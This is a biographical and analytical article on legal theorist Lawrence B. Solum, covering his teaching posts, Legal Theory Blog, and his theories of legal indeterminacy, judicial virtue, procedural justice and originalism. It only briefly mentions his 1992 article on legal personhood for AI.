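# Lawrence B. Solum: Career, Constitutional Theory and the 1992 Article on Legal Personhood for AI

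## Education, teaching posts and Legal Theory Blog

Lawrence B. Solum (born 1954) is an American legal theorist who teaches at Texas A&M University School of Law. Legal theorists ask general questions about law, such as what a judge should do when the rules leave a case open. Much of Solum's work concerns originalism, a family of theories holding that a constitutional text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted and that this meaning should constrain judges.

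Scholars of the US Constitution read Lawrence B. Solum mainly for his work on constitutional theory. A wider group of law professors knows him through Legal Theory Blog, where he has selected and announced new papers since the early 2000s. Readers interested in artificial intelligence are more likely to know one article, "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992), in which he asked whether an AI could become a legal person, an entity that the law treats as having rights and duties.

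He has also written on court procedure, evidence and the internet. When the University of Virginia School of Law hired him in 2020, it said he had written more than 80 articles. It also said that a paper on domain names he wrote with Karl Manheim helped persuade ICANN, which manages the internet's naming system, to add new top-level domains and auction them. This claim calls for some caution because it comes from an employer describing a new hire. According to the same announcement, he is not a conservative, unlike many originalists, and he thinks originalism sometimes leads to progressive results.

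### Education and teaching posts

Solum told the University of Virginia that he knew at 14 that he wanted to teach constitutional law, after hearing a recording of a student debate featuring Laurence Tribe, later a well-known constitutional scholar at Harvard. He graduated from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1981 with a degree in philosophy and the department's highest honors, and from Harvard Law School in 1984, magna cum laude. (The years come from a lawyers' directory, Justia's *Lawrence B. Solum*.) At Harvard he was an editor of the *Harvard Law Review*. He counts the moral philosopher Philippa Foot among his mentors.

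Before teaching, Solum worked at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, a New York law firm, and held a short post as a law clerk, or legal assistant, to Judge William A. Norris of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Biographies differ on the order. The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers at whose events Solum has often spoken, puts the firm first, while Virginia lists the clerkship first without saying that it came first. The clerkship is usually dated 1984 to 1985, straight after his graduation, and if those dates are right, the firm must have come second. Both jobs must have been brief, because Solum said in 2020 that he had taught for 35 years, which means he started around 1985.

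His first long post was at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, part of Loyola Marymount University, where he wrote the 1992 article. He stayed for many years, until Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher at the University of San Diego, persuaded him to move there. Solum publicly thanks one person every Thanksgiving, and he chose Alexander in *Giving Thanks* (2026), a post on Legal Theory Blog. He calls the move "an important turning point" in his development as a scholar. He writes that conversations at San Diego with Alexander, Michael Rappaport, Michael Ramsey and others began a period of growth that led to his ongoing series of articles on originalism and on textualism, a related approach to reading statutes. Alexander's work on authors' intentions pushed Solum to develop his own view of public meaning, and Solum describes him as "both a true friend and a fierce opponent". To tell the two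 Larrys apart, colleagues called Alexander "Low Tech Larry" and Solum "High Tech Larry".

The thank-you note was written some twenty years later and is bound to be generous, but the dates do not contradict it. They suggest that San Diego contributed more to the start of the project than to its results. Solum's book-length debate with Robert W. Bennett, *Constitutional Originalism*, came out in 2011, and his article "The Fixation Thesis" in 2015, both well after he had left.

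By then he had moved to the University of Illinois, probably in 2005, since a January 2006 comment under Leiter Reports' *Corporate Law Scholar Hurt from Marquette to Illinois* (2006) refers to "last year's acquisition of Larry Solum". Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law who tracks faculty moves on the blog, described Illinois at the time as recruiting aggressively from other law schools. An author's note at the bookseller Alibris, *Lawrence B Solum*, lists Solum's Illinois titles as the John E. Cribbet chair in law, a professorship in philosophy and an associate deanship for faculty and research. Leiter Reports' *Lash from Loyola/LA to Illinois* (2009) reported that Kurt Lash would leave Loyola to direct a new Program in Constitutional Theory, History and Law at Illinois jointly with Solum.

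Solum did not stay long to run it. The Faculty Lounge's *Law School Faculty Lateral Moves 2011* (2011) lists his move from Illinois to Georgetown. Randy Barnett, another prominent originalist, was already there, and the law blogger Josh Blackman greeted the news with a punning headline, *Barnett and Solum on the same faculty that is semantically unprecedented* (2011). Solum held the Carmack Waterhouse chair at Georgetown. In 2017 he testified before Congress during Neil Gorsuch's Supreme Court confirmation.

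In the fall of 2019, Solum was a visitor at Virginia, where he taught civil procedure, a standard first-year course on the rules for conducting a lawsuit. He had earlier visited Boston University and the University of Southern California. Virginia hired him permanently from August 2020. Solum told the school that he especially enjoyed first-year students. He said that after 35 years he still prepared for several hours before each class.

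Solum's latest move is to Texas A&M. Leiter included it in his running list in Leiter Reports (2026) by January 26, 2026. The final version, *Lateral hires in law with tenure or on tenure-track, 2025-26*, gives summer or fall 2026 as the general starting time. By September 7, Solum was signing as a member of the Texas A&M law faculty. Georgetown Law's *Nonresident Scholars* page still lists him at Virginia, and in early December 2026 the menu of his own blog still linked his name to his old Virginia profile.

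### Legal Theory Blog

Legal Theory Blog has outlasted about four of these jobs. Michael Madison, a law professor who has read it since it began, dates it to "2002 (at least)" in TaxProf Blog's *Shout Out to Larry Solum and the Legal Theory Blog* (2025). On the original site, *Legal Theory Blog* (2005), Solum told readers to expect news and discussion of current writing on the philosophy of law, the economic analysis of law, and theory in fields from torts to what people then called cyberlaw. The blog's motto, "All the theory that fits", plays on the *New York Times* motto.

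Most posts announce new papers. Law professors usually put a manuscript on SSRN, an online archive, months before a journal prints it, and far more papers appear there than anyone can read. Solum chooses some and gives each a short post in a fixed format, with the author's name and school, the title, the journal if one has accepted the paper, and the author's abstract. He announces his own work the same way. In Legal Theory Blog's *Solum on Constitutional Theory* (2026), he refers to himself in the third person and gives the abstract of his article "For Constitutional Theory", due in the *California Law Review*, adding only a line welcoming comments. He posted it on the same day as notices of papers on delegation and human rights standards.

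Solum makes the selection by hand. Madison thinks this is the key to the blog, and calls it "a mostly analog filter in a world of digital noise". To Madison, a link there means that a human being paid attention. Solum seldom comments on other people's work, so the few phrases of praise he uses carry weight. He was using "Highly recommended" by February 2005, when he applied it to Kurt Lash's talk at UCLA on the history of the Ninth Amendment. Lash was later his co-director at Illinois. A rarer phrase is "Download it while it's hot!", which Madison compares to the handshake that the judge Paul Hollywood gives the best bakers on a British television contest.

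On Saturdays Solum singles out one paper as the Download of the Week. His choice for November 7, 2026, was "How Tort Law Drives Change" by Nora Freeman Engstrom and Lisa Qian (Legal Theory Blog, *Download of the Week*, 2026). Drawing on settlement agreements, company records and nearly ninety interviews, Engstrom and Qian argue that organizations also change their behavior because of what they learn from injury lawsuits. The usual view attributes any safety gains from these lawsuits to making defendants pay. The Legal Theory Bookworm, which also appears on Saturdays, singles out a book.

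In its early years the blog carried more of Solum's own argument. In *Legitimacy*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, the political philosopher Chris Bertram (2003) introduced and quoted at length from Solum's essay there on what makes a state's interest in passing a law "legitimate". Solum planned to trace the phrase from the turn of the twentieth century through the New Deal to the present. He would then test the idea that a state has no legitimate interest in promoting morality, using *Lawrence v. Texas*, in which the Supreme Court had struck down a ban on gay sex only weeks earlier. Solum later used the blog to answer Steve Griffin's questions about "Semantic Originalism", a paper Solum had written. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Larry Solum on Semantic Originalism* recommended the exchange to anyone unsure whether to read the whole paper.

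Legal Theory Blog began on Blogger and then spent years on Typepad, a platform popular with lawyers that shut down on September 30, 2025. According to Religion Clause's *Law and Religion Blogosphere Is Shrinking* (2025), some law blogs moved and others closed, including Mirror of Justice, which had covered Catholic legal theory for more than twenty years. Legal Theory Blog moved to WordPress. An October 2025 comment under Leiter Reports' *New blog URLS, for Prawfs, Legal Theory Blog* (2025) lists the new addresses. According to the comment, each post also goes to Bluesky immediately and to X a day later. A free email edition, Legal Theory Stack, is available on Substack.

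Evidence of the blog's influence consists mostly of praise from other academics. Bertram called it "one of the jewels of the blogosphere" as early as July 2003, The Volokh Conspiracy called it a "must read" for law professors, and Georgetown's page describes it as influential. Madison goes furthest, ranking it among the most significant public contributions to legal education in 25 years, though he also mentions that Solum was generous in commenting on his early work. None of them gives figures for readers or downloads. Madison also reports that law professors take note when a link to their work appears and that some celebrate when Solum adds one of his marks, which is better evidence than the praise, at least of the blog's standing among legal scholars.

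### The Legal Theory Lexicon

Alongside the notices, Solum publishes the *Legal Theory Lexicon*, a series of short introductions to ideas that law students encounter without explanation. It dates back to at least September 2003 and now has its own site. In the entry on legal theory and its neighboring fields, Solum describes the intended reader as a law student, especially a first-year student interested in theory.

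The entry on the veil of ignorance in Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026) is a good example of how Solum teaches. He first describes the veil as a thought experiment, "the philosophical equivalent of a hypothetical". Law students know hypotheticals well, since professors use invented cases to test rules in class. Next he reminds students of something they have probably just discovered, that their professors care more about whether a rule is good than about what the rule is. He then uses a distinction from an earlier entry to explain that one can judge a rule from two points of view, either *ex post*, looking back at a dispute that has already happened, or *ex ante*, looking ahead to what the rule will lead people to do.

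The veil of ignorance is the forward-looking view taken to its limit. John Rawls, the American political philosopher who made the device famous, asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it, including whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. They could not choose rules that favor themselves, because they would not know which rules those were. A student can get from a classroom habit to one of the central arguments of modern political philosophy in a few small steps.

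Solum also takes positions in these introductory entries. A week earlier, in the *Legal Theory Lexicon* entry on holdings (2026), he explained the difference between the holding of a case, which binds later courts, and dicta, the judge's other remarks, which can only persuade. He observes that a student may now reach the second year with only a vague sense of the difference. He thinks this is no accident, because the distinction fits badly with American legal thought since the legal realists, scholars of the early twentieth century who doubted that formal rules explain what judges decide. Plenty of law professors would agree with this claim about intellectual history, but a student might want to know that others tell the history differently.

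Leiter, who has written a good deal on the realists, has objected to another entry on just this ground. In *The realist critique of “formalism” according to Solum* (Leiter Reports, 2020), he calls the Lexicon a useful resource but complains that its account of the realist attack on formalism describes only one paper by Felix Cohen. He thinks Solum describes that paper well, but that Cohen's argument does not represent the movement, so a beginner who relied on the entry would get a skewed idea of the other realists.

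### What a notice implies about Solum's view

Readers of the Lexicon know whose opinion they are reading, but the notices are easier to misread because nearly all the words in them are other people's. A reader can infer that Solum looked at a paper and thought it worth passing on, but not that he agrees with it. For example, in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* for October 17, 2026, he chose "Legislative Intention" by Charles F. Capps. Capps assumes that a court reading a statute should look for what the legislature intended to communicate, and addresses how a body with hundreds of members can have an intention at all. Solum's own approach starts from the public meaning of the words, and he had argued with Alexander over intentions for decades, but he still gave the paper the most prominent place he has for an article. "Highly recommended" is likewise a judgment of a paper's quality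 and doesn't mean that Solum agrees with it.

The Bookworm needs more careful reading because it says it "recommends" each book. On December 5, 2026, Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Bookworm* (2026) recommended *The War against Law* by David Dyzenhaus, which attacks common good constitutionalism, the view that judges should read a constitution so as to promote the common good. The post calls the book "groundbreaking" and repeats its charge that a group of British lawyers really wants rule by an illiberal executive. Solum introduces this text with "Here is a description", and it reads like publisher's copy. Although he recommended the book, the post gives no grounds for attributing the charge to him.

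## Legal indeterminacy, judicial virtue and fair procedure

When Solum began teaching at Loyola in the mid-1980s, American law professors were arguing fiercely about how much legal rules influence judges' decisions. The critical legal studies movement, a left-wing school of legal scholars, thought they had very little influence. Solum disagreed, but he accepted that the rules often leave a judge with a choice. In his later work, he asks what kind of judge should make that choice and why the losing side should accept it.

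### The indeterminacy debate

Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, calls the critics' claim the indeterminacy thesis. Its strong form holds that existing statutes, regulations and court decisions let a judge justify any result in any case. Critics often argued for the thesis by finding a counterrule for each rule. Duncan Kennedy, a leading figure in the movement, took an example from contract law. Courts will not enforce a change to a contract if one side agrees to pay more and gets nothing new in return. But a judge who wants to enforce the change can find that the parties silently cancelled the old contract and made a new one. Kennedy drew a cautious conclusion from such examples, but others drew much stronger ones.

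The strong thesis covers every case, so a single counterexample defeats it. Solum offers the first paragraph of his own article, which does not slander Gore Vidal. If Vidal sued over it, a court could only find for Solum. Another counterexample is that walking a dog does not violate antitrust law. A critic might reply that the dog walker could have been jaywalking. Solum thinks this reply concedes the point, because a critic who has to add facts to change the answer has accepted that the original facts had an answer.

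This does not mean that the law settles everything, and Solum introduces a possibility between the two extremes. The set *I* contains every order a judge could conceivably issue in a case, however absurd. The set *L* contains the orders that fit the law as a whole, including constitutions, statutes and case law.

- The law is determinate in that case if *L* has exactly one member.
- The law is indeterminate if *L* is identical to *I*, so that the law excludes nothing.
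- The law is underdeterminate if *L* leaves out some members of *I*.

The last definition, read literally, also covers cases with only one lawful result, since a set of one result excludes nearly all others. Solum clearly means cases with more than one.

Suppose a statute sets the punishment for a crime at five to ten years in prison. A judge cannot impose twenty years, but she can impose seven or eight, and the statute does not settle which. Precedents or sentencing guidelines might narrow the range, and they count too, because the question is what all the legal materials together allow. If seven and eight both remain open, she has to choose on some other ground, such as policy. A critic can use her choice to show that the law does not fix the sentence, but not that she could have imposed twenty years.

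Solum uses the distinction against one of the critics' favorite examples. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35. Girardeau Spann argued that the purpose of this rule may be to ensure maturity, so a court could allow a precocious 34-year-old to serve. Solum replies that an immature eleven-year-old still could not serve, so Spann's reading replaces a strict limit with a looser one.

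The critics' best answer came from Joseph Singer, who agreed that many results are predictable but denied that legal rules explain why. He argued that lawyers can predict results because they know the community's customs, the institution they are dealing with and the ideology of its judges. More examples of easy cases would not refute this argument, because Singer accepts that their results are predictable.

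Solum asks how these forces could produce the result without going through the rules. Judges say that rules constrain them, and the simplest explanation is that they read the rules and try to stay within them. Ideology can hardly explain every dull case in which the judge has no stake, though some judges may decide on ideology and add legal reasons afterwards. Some psychological process may also mislead judges about their own reasons, but the critics had not worked out what it was. This argument shifts the burden of proof to Singer more than it refutes him. It's convincing for traffic offenses and less so for contested constitutional cases, where ideology is a more plausible rival explanation.

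Solum concludes that the law underdetermines many actual cases but limits the courts even in the hardest ones. For example, a court will give judgment to one of the parties, not to someone unconnected with the case. He leaves open how much choice remains in ordinary cases, which is partly an empirical question. He suspects that law professors overestimate it because they teach from appellate decisions. Most disputes never reach appeal, and casebook editors tend to pick unsettled cases because they are good for teaching.

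Solum notes in a later abstract that he has revised some of the article's views, but he kept the idea of underdeterminacy, which returns in his constitutional theory as the "construction zone". Other scholars still debate the underlying question. *Constitutional Interpretation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces today's divisions on the Supreme Court to disputes about how determinate legal texts are. In *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, Daniel Pi returns to the strong thesis and offers two theorems meant to show that neither precedents nor statutes can limit the correct outcomes of any dispute. On this view, any regularity in decisions must come from outside the law, such as from economic pressures or social conditioning.

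Solum dealt with an argument of this type in 1987. He granted that it is logically possible to read "motor vehicle" as excluding blue Mercedes on Tuesdays. But he replied that no driver or judge has any reason to act on that possibility, because people who share a language already agree on much of what their rules mean. If Pi's theorems concern only what is logically possible, the same reply applies to them.

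### Virtue jurisprudence

A judge still has to choose between seven years and eight, and Solum thinks the judge's character matters a great deal. Virtue jurisprudence is his attempt to build a theory of law on Aristotle's ethics, which starts from good character rather than from rules or consequences. *Virtue Jurisprudence* (Solum, 2003) begins with defects such as corruption and incompetence. This is a sensible place to start, since people who disagree about politics can still agree that a judge should not take bribes.

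Solum (2006), in *Natural Justice*, gives a fuller list of the traits that make judges good or bad. Greed and a taste for luxury can lead a judge into corruption. A judge also needs civic courage, because the law may require an unpopular decision, as it did of judges who ordered school integration in the South. A lazy judge can do harm too, for instance by ending a case without a trial just to clear it from her docket. On anger, Solum asks which *Star Trek* character would make the best judge. Mr. Spock feels no anger and Dr. McCoy loses his temper easily, so Solum prefers Captain Kirk, who gets angry at injustice but stays in control.

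The two most important virtues are practical wisdom and justice. Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose a workable response. Justice is harder to define because people disagree about what is fair.

Solum illustrates the problem with an empty plot of land called Greenacre. Ben has bought it, and Alice has planted a garden on it. One judge might think fairness favors Ben, who relied on property law when he paid. Another might prefer Alice, who is putting the land to use. A third might think the whole system of property unjust and give the land to Carla, who is poorer than both. If justice means acting on one's own view of fairness, all three judges could claim to be just, and nobody could safely buy land.

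Solum therefore understands justice as lawfulness. A just judge has internalized her community's laws and widely shared norms and relies on them even when she would have written them differently. In the 2003 article, he divides this virtue into impartiality, which he describes as even-handed sympathy for the people affected, and integrity, which is respect for the law and concern for its coherence.

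Solum then defines a legally correct decision as one that a virtuous judge would characteristically make in the same circumstances. The actual judge need not be virtuous. A judge who takes a bribe from the side that deserved to win may still reach the correct result, though for the wrong reason. Solum reserves the term "virtuous decision" for a correct decision made for the right reasons.

A lawful judge must sometimes depart from the wording of a rule, because no general rule can cover every case. A ban on vehicles in a park, for example, may include no exception for ambulances. Aristotle's term for such departures is usually translated as "equity". In a talk published by Catholic University of America as *The Judicial Virtues*, Solum warned of judges who impose their own vision of society and of judges who are "too lawful" and miss the purpose of a rule.

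Equity risks letting the judge's private view of fairness back in. Solum has three answers. The judge may correct a rule only to serve the rule's own purpose; if she is just, she will not want to evade the law; and if she is wise, she will see which facts matter. An outsider can check only the first by reading her opinion, and the public has to trust her character for the other two.

### Philippa Foot and the purpose of law

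Solum's mentor Philippa Foot provides much of the philosophical basis for this. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot argued that we judge living things by the standard of their own kind. Cats have four legs, so a cat with three has a defect, even if it copes well. Human beings are social animals that use language and reason, and on this view they need the virtues to live well, much as an eagle needs good eyesight. Solum extends the argument to lawfulness. People cannot carry out complicated projects together unless they can rely on one another to follow shared rules, so he thinks a well-functioning human being is disposed to follow them.

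He admits that this is an empirical claim, and in *Natural Justice* he assumes it for the sake of argument. He adds, as a limit, that norms that clearly hinder human flourishing do not bind a virtuous person, so a virtuous judge need not be loyal to a wicked regime. But somebody has to decide which norms are that bad, and people disagree about this as well.

Foot also influenced Solum's account of what laws are for. In *Virtue as the End of Law*, Solum (2017) argues that legislation should promote human flourishing and help people acquire the virtues. Most of his proposals are less intrusive than this sounds. Children are more likely to develop courage and good temper if they grow up in peace, without severe poverty and in stable, loving families, so in his view the law should prevent domestic violence and might provide generous family leave.

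Solum openly assumes that legislators can aim at flourishing, and he concedes that scientists know little about how people acquire virtues. He also sets aside the challenge from the philosopher John Doris, who used social psychology to question whether stable character traits exist. If Doris is right, Solum's theory of judging is also weakened, because there would be little point in selecting judges for their character.

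### Circularity and disagreement

Solum introduced virtue ethics to students in a November 2003 Lexicon entry on Legal Theory Blog. The next day, the blog post *Against Virtue* (2003) objected that his definition of a correct decision seemed "excessively formal". One can take this objection further against the 2006 version, in which Solum defines a judicial virtue as a disposition that, together with the other virtues, reliably leads to just decisions. If a just decision is a lawful one, and a lawful decision is what a virtuous judge would make, the definitions are circular.

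His account of the individual virtues avoids this circularity. We can recognize courage by how a person handles fear, without knowing how any lawsuit should end. We can also identify lawfulness from the community's laws and norms, which exist before the judge takes up the case. But this answer somewhat weakens the theory. When the laws and norms settle a case, they explain why the decision is correct, and the judge's virtue adds little to the explanation. When they don't, the explanation depends mostly on practical wisdom, the virtue that is hardest to describe without pointing to good decisions.

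Solum answers the complaint that the theory gives no guidance by arguing, as Aristotle did, that no ethical theory can supply rules for every situation, just as no textbook can for medicine or navigation. The wise person reasons well and can explain her reasons. Judges who lack the virtues should still aim at the decision a virtuous judge would make. This is a fair defense of the theory as an account of good judging, but it will not help a judge choose between a sentence of seven years and one of eight.

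Two virtuous judges might well disagree about that sentence. In the 2003 article, Solum argues that a virtue-centered theory best explains how judges can disagree lawfully. On this theory, both sentences are correct if a virtuous judge could characteristically choose either. Appeal courts apply a similar idea when they leave a trial judge's finding of fact alone unless it is "clearly erroneous". In *Virtue Jurisprudence* (2007), Solum cites Judge Learned Hand's remark that it is "idle" to try to define that phrase.

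This works less well when judges disagree about what the law consists of. At the Catholic University of America event, Jamal Greene of Columbia Law School pointed out that Americans disagree about whether "equal protection of the laws" forbids race-based affirmative action or requires it. He thinks the legal materials give no clear answer, and suggested that constitutional judges need humility above all. His example is a problem for Solum, whose just judge relies on norms that the community widely shares.

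Praising a judge's character may not help much either. In the reading course for *America at 250*, the Federalist Society asks readers to find the virtues and vices in both the majority and the dissents in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. It also asks whether their assessment changes given that justices in the majority held to their reasoning under public threats. A reader could credit those justices with courage and still think they got the law wrong.

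The legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar agrees that judges need a set of virtues but argues that a virtue-centered approach cannot be legitimate on its own, and she would add civic friendship. Solum's work on procedure suggests that good character also cannot replace a party's chance to be heard, since even an excellent judge would treat a party unfairly by deciding the case without it.

### Procedural justice

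Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, argues that substantive law could not guide people without procedure, although lawyers often assume that it can and that procedure matters only in court. People do not know all the law or all the facts, general rules leave details open, and everyone tends to favor their own side. For example, two neighbors may agree that each should stay on their own land but disagree about where the boundary runs. A court resolves the dispute by applying the general rule in an order about a particular fence.

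Courts also make mistakes. No system can avoid them entirely, and coming close would cost far too much. Some people will therefore lose cases they should have won, and the judgment will bind them anyway. Solum calls this the hard problem of procedural justice, because it is difficult to say why they should feel obliged to comply.

One familiar view, that procedure should aim at accurate results, is plainly partly right, but it offers little to someone whose own result was wrong. Another view is that procedure should balance accuracy against cost. The Supreme Court took this approach in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighing the interest at stake and the risk of error against the burden on the government of providing more procedure. This balancing may be sensible for society as a whole, but the only justification it offers someone who wrongly lost is that preventing the mistake would have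 been too expensive.

Solum also considers the opposite extreme, which defines a correct outcome as whatever a process of fair and equal participation produces. He rejects this as a complete theory too, because it has the odd consequence that a fair trial could never reach the wrong result.

Solum's own position in *Procedural Justice* is that a procedure is usually fair only if the people it will finally bind have a reasonable opportunity to take part. He argues that the value of taking part does not reduce to its effect on accuracy or cost. If a court orders a woman to repay a debt without telling her about the case, she can object that it bound her without hearing her, even if the court has complete bank records, the amount is right, and the case costs almost nothing. In practice, a hearing will often make the result more accurate, since a defendant may be the only one who knows that she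 paid in cash, but on Solum's view the right to be heard does not depend on this.

The right is modest. His Participation Principle sets a minimum of notice and an opportunity to be heard, where feasible, and under a second principle courts should aim at legally correct results. The word "usually" matters in mass litigation, where thousands of people may have similar claims and cannot all appear in person. Participation is also a condition of fairness but does not guarantee it. The theory therefore gives the woman in the example a strong complaint, but it is less useful to someone who had a full hearing and lost because the court made a mistake, which is the hard problem Solum began with.

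## How Solum's originalism works

In American constitutional cases, the highest law that Solum's just judge relies on is the Constitution. Its text dates mostly from the eighteenth century, so she needs to know how to read it and why she should follow it. Solum answers the first question with a claim about language and the second with a claim about what judges ought to do. A person could accept either claim and reject the other.

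In *The Fixation Thesis*, Solum (2015) traces the word "originalism" to Paul Brest, who coined it in a 1980 article attacking the approach. Early originalists looked for the intentions of the framers, the men who drafted the Constitution. Critics replied that courts could hardly recover the intentions of a large convention, let alone those of the state conventions that ratified the Constitution. In 1986 Antonin Scalia, soon to join the Supreme Court, urged originalists to look for original meaning instead. Many, including Solum, now look for public meaning, which is what the words conveyed to the public at the time.

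In *Constitutional Originalism* (2011), Solum defends originalism and Robert Bennett argues against it. Solum's version rests on four ideas: the meaning of the text is fixed at adoption, the public meaning is the one that counts, the text constrains judges, and finding out what a text means is different from giving it legal effect. His later articles mostly develop these ideas one at a time.

### From words to communicative content

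A reader starts with the ordinary meanings of the words and the grammar that joins them, but in *Originalist Methodology* (2017) Solum calls word meaning without context "sparse". The word "state", for example, can mean a nation, a condition or one of the fifty states, and only the context shows that the Constitution uses it in the last sense. The president must be a "natural born citizen", which Solum notes in *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (2010) could in theory mean a citizen whose birth was natural. That reading might bar anyone born by caesarean section, but the context rules it out.

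Solum uses the term "communicative content" for what a text conveys through its words, grammar and context. He prefers this term because lawyers also use "meaning" for other things. A client who asks what the First Amendment means for her libel suit wants to know how it applies. A historian who asks what the drafters meant to achieve wants to know their purpose. Someone who asks whether "arms" in the Second Amendment are weapons or limbs is asking about communicative content.

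Solum returned to the role of context in "Conceptual Translation", a paper he announced in Legal Theory Blog's *Solum on Conceptual Translation* (2026). He argues that judges constantly talk about context and ordinary meaning but have missed two developments in the philosophy of language. One is speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as promising or giving orders. The other is Paul Grice's work on how listeners use more than the words to infer what a speaker means. For example, a dinner guest who asks whether you can pass the salt is making a request, although the question is literally about your ability.

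Solum thinks this gap leads judges into an error he calls "semantic stuffing". They notice that context has added something to a text, then force the addition into the definition of a single word. One of his examples is *Yates v. United States* (2015), about a fishing captain accused of having undersized fish thrown overboard to hide them from inspectors. The statute made it a crime to destroy a "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. A plurality of the Supreme Court held that the phrase covered only objects used to record or preserve information, which excluded fish. But a fish is a tangible object, so Solum's diagnosis implies that any narrower scope came from the context and not from a special meaning of "object". The result might be the same either way, but a judge who looks for the limit in the context has to show evidence of that context.

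### The fixation thesis

Article IV of the Constitution requires the United States to protect each state against invasion and, at the request of the state's legislature or governor, against "domestic Violence". In the eighteenth century this phrase referred to riots and insurrections within a state, though today it usually refers to abuse within a family or a couple. Someone who read the clause as a promise of federal help for abused spouses would be mistaken about what the words mean, even if such help were desirable.

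The fixation thesis applies this point to the whole text. It holds that the communicative content of each provision became fixed when it was framed and ratified. Solum argues that communication depends on how people use words and what context readers share at the time, and that later events cannot change either. He thinks this is true of other writing too. In a medieval English letter, "deer" could mean any animal, so a modern reader who took the word in its current sense might misunderstand the letter badly. Solum argues that anyone who accepts this for letters but not for the Constitution must explain how constitutional communication works instead.

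Originalists disagree about whether a provision's meaning is fixed when it is framed or when it is ratified. The difference usually matters little, because only a few years separate the two. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, on congressional pay, is the exception. Congress sent it to the states in 1789, and they finished ratifying it in 1992.

The thesis allows a good deal of change. People can revise their beliefs about what a text means, for example when they find new evidence, and they can apply a fixed meaning to new things. Solum imagines a dormitory rule, written before anyone there had heard of futons, that bars residents from putting their own furniture in the common areas. The rule covers futons, although the meaning of "furniture" has not changed. For the same reason, freedom of speech can cover the internet.

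Solum presents fixation as a factual claim. An interpretation is true or false, though there may be too little evidence to show which. This does not establish what judges should do. For example, the Confederate constitution also has fixed communicative content, but no court enforces it.

### Construction and the construction zone

Solum uses "interpretation" for finding a text's communicative content and "construction" for giving that content legal effect. Construction takes place in every case, but it is easy to miss when the text is clear. For example, the legal rule that each state has two senators repeats the text. Even here, the meaning of "two" cannot explain why anyone should obey the rule. Obeying it requires a normative reason, such as the fact that the people adopted the Constitution.

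Construction is easier to see when a clause is vague. The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech". A ban on all political speech would plainly violate it, but the words do not settle whether Congress may limit the size of billboards along federal highways. A historian could know exactly how people used the phrase in 1791 and still not find an answer. Courts have filled the gap with doctrines, including one that treats laws aimed at what people say differently from neutral rules about the time, place and manner of speaking. Solum claims that judges did not find these doctrines in the linguistic meaning of the clause, but he does not claim that the doctrines are wrong.

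The billboard law falls in what Solum calls the construction zone, the set of cases that the communicative content leaves open. This zone is the constitutional version of the underdeterminacy he described in 1987. Its main cause is vagueness, which Solum distinguishes from ambiguity. An ambiguous word has several senses, and readers can usually work out the right one from context. "Tall" is vague because even with more context, no one can say exactly how many inches make a man tall. Gaps and contradictions in a text can also leave a case open.

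Solum (2013), in *Originalism and Constitutional Construction*, argues that the construction zone can't be eliminated, because the Constitution contains general, abstract and vague provisions. Richard Fallon, a Harvard constitutional scholar, argues in *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* that provisions often lack an original public meaning definite enough to settle disputed cases. If he is right, the zone contains most of what the Supreme Court argues about. Solum's theory allows for this possibility, and he leaves the size of the zone to be determined by historical research on each clause.

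He also leaves open how judges should decide cases in the zone. They might defer to elected officials whenever the text gives no clear answer, or they might aim for the most just result. Solum points out that a rule of deference would rest on a normative argument but would still keep a judge's own politics out of particular cases. This is a good reply to the charge that construction lets judges do as they like. But because he leaves the choice open, two judges who accept everything in these articles could decide the billboard case differently.

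### The constraint principle

The constraint principle is the normative half of the theory. Solum usually defends a minimal version that nearly all originalists could accept. It starts with the legal rules that would result from translating the Constitution's communicative content directly into law. Courts may add doctrines to these rules, as they did for billboards, but their doctrines and decisions must not contradict them. Courts must also give effect to all of the content, so they cannot ignore a clause. A stricter version would require judges to derive every doctrine from the text.

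Solum allows exceptions in extraordinary circumstances. He imagines a plague that kills everyone over thirty and disrupts the state legislatures, so nobody is old enough to be president and the states cannot pass an amendment in time. The First Amendment poses a more ordinary difficulty, because it mentions only Congress, yet courts also apply it to the executive and to other courts. In 2010 Solum acknowledged that doctrine seems to depart from the text here and that the issue needed much more discussion. An originalist who wants to keep these protections has to find another basis for them in the Constitution or treat them as an exception.

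The main rival to the principle is constitutional pluralism. Philip Bobbitt, one of its best-known defenders, lists six kinds of constitutional argument, based on text, history, structure, precedent, the American ethos and prudence. A pluralist can agree that the meaning of the text is fixed and still think a strong argument of another kind may outweigh it. Solum therefore needs a moral or political reason to give the text priority, and he offers two: the rule of law and legitimacy.

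### The Gorsuch hearing

He presented both to the Senate in March 2017, at the confirmation hearing of Neil Gorsuch, President Trump's first nominee to the Supreme Court. In *Statement of Lawrence B. Solum* (2017), he argued that if the text does not bind the justices, nothing else reliably will. Precedent cannot, he argued, because the Court can overrule its earlier decisions or distinguish them until little is left. Solum writes the volume on precedent in *Moore's Federal Practice*, a standard legal treatise, and had read hundreds of cases for it.

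His argument from legitimacy compares two ways of making constitutional law. Large majorities approved every provision of the Constitution, while the alternative, as he sees it, is a majority vote in "a committee of nine" whom nobody elected. He conceded that women and enslaved people had no vote in the late eighteenth century, but thought the written Constitution was still the more democratic of the two. (His statement says that three-fifths of the states must ratify an amendment. Article V requires three-fourths.)

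Both arguments are strongest when the alternative to originalism is a judge who feels free to override the text. A pluralist might reply that precedent, structure and public criticism together restrain judges fairly well, even if none does alone. The arguments also have less force in the construction zone, where the text can't restrain an originalist judge either. Solum responds to pluralism in "For Constitutional Theory". According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he argues that originalism does better than pluralism on both the rule of law and legitimacy. He also prefers judges who disclose their normative foundations to "constitutional opportunism", in which judges pick the result first and hide this behind insincere reasons.

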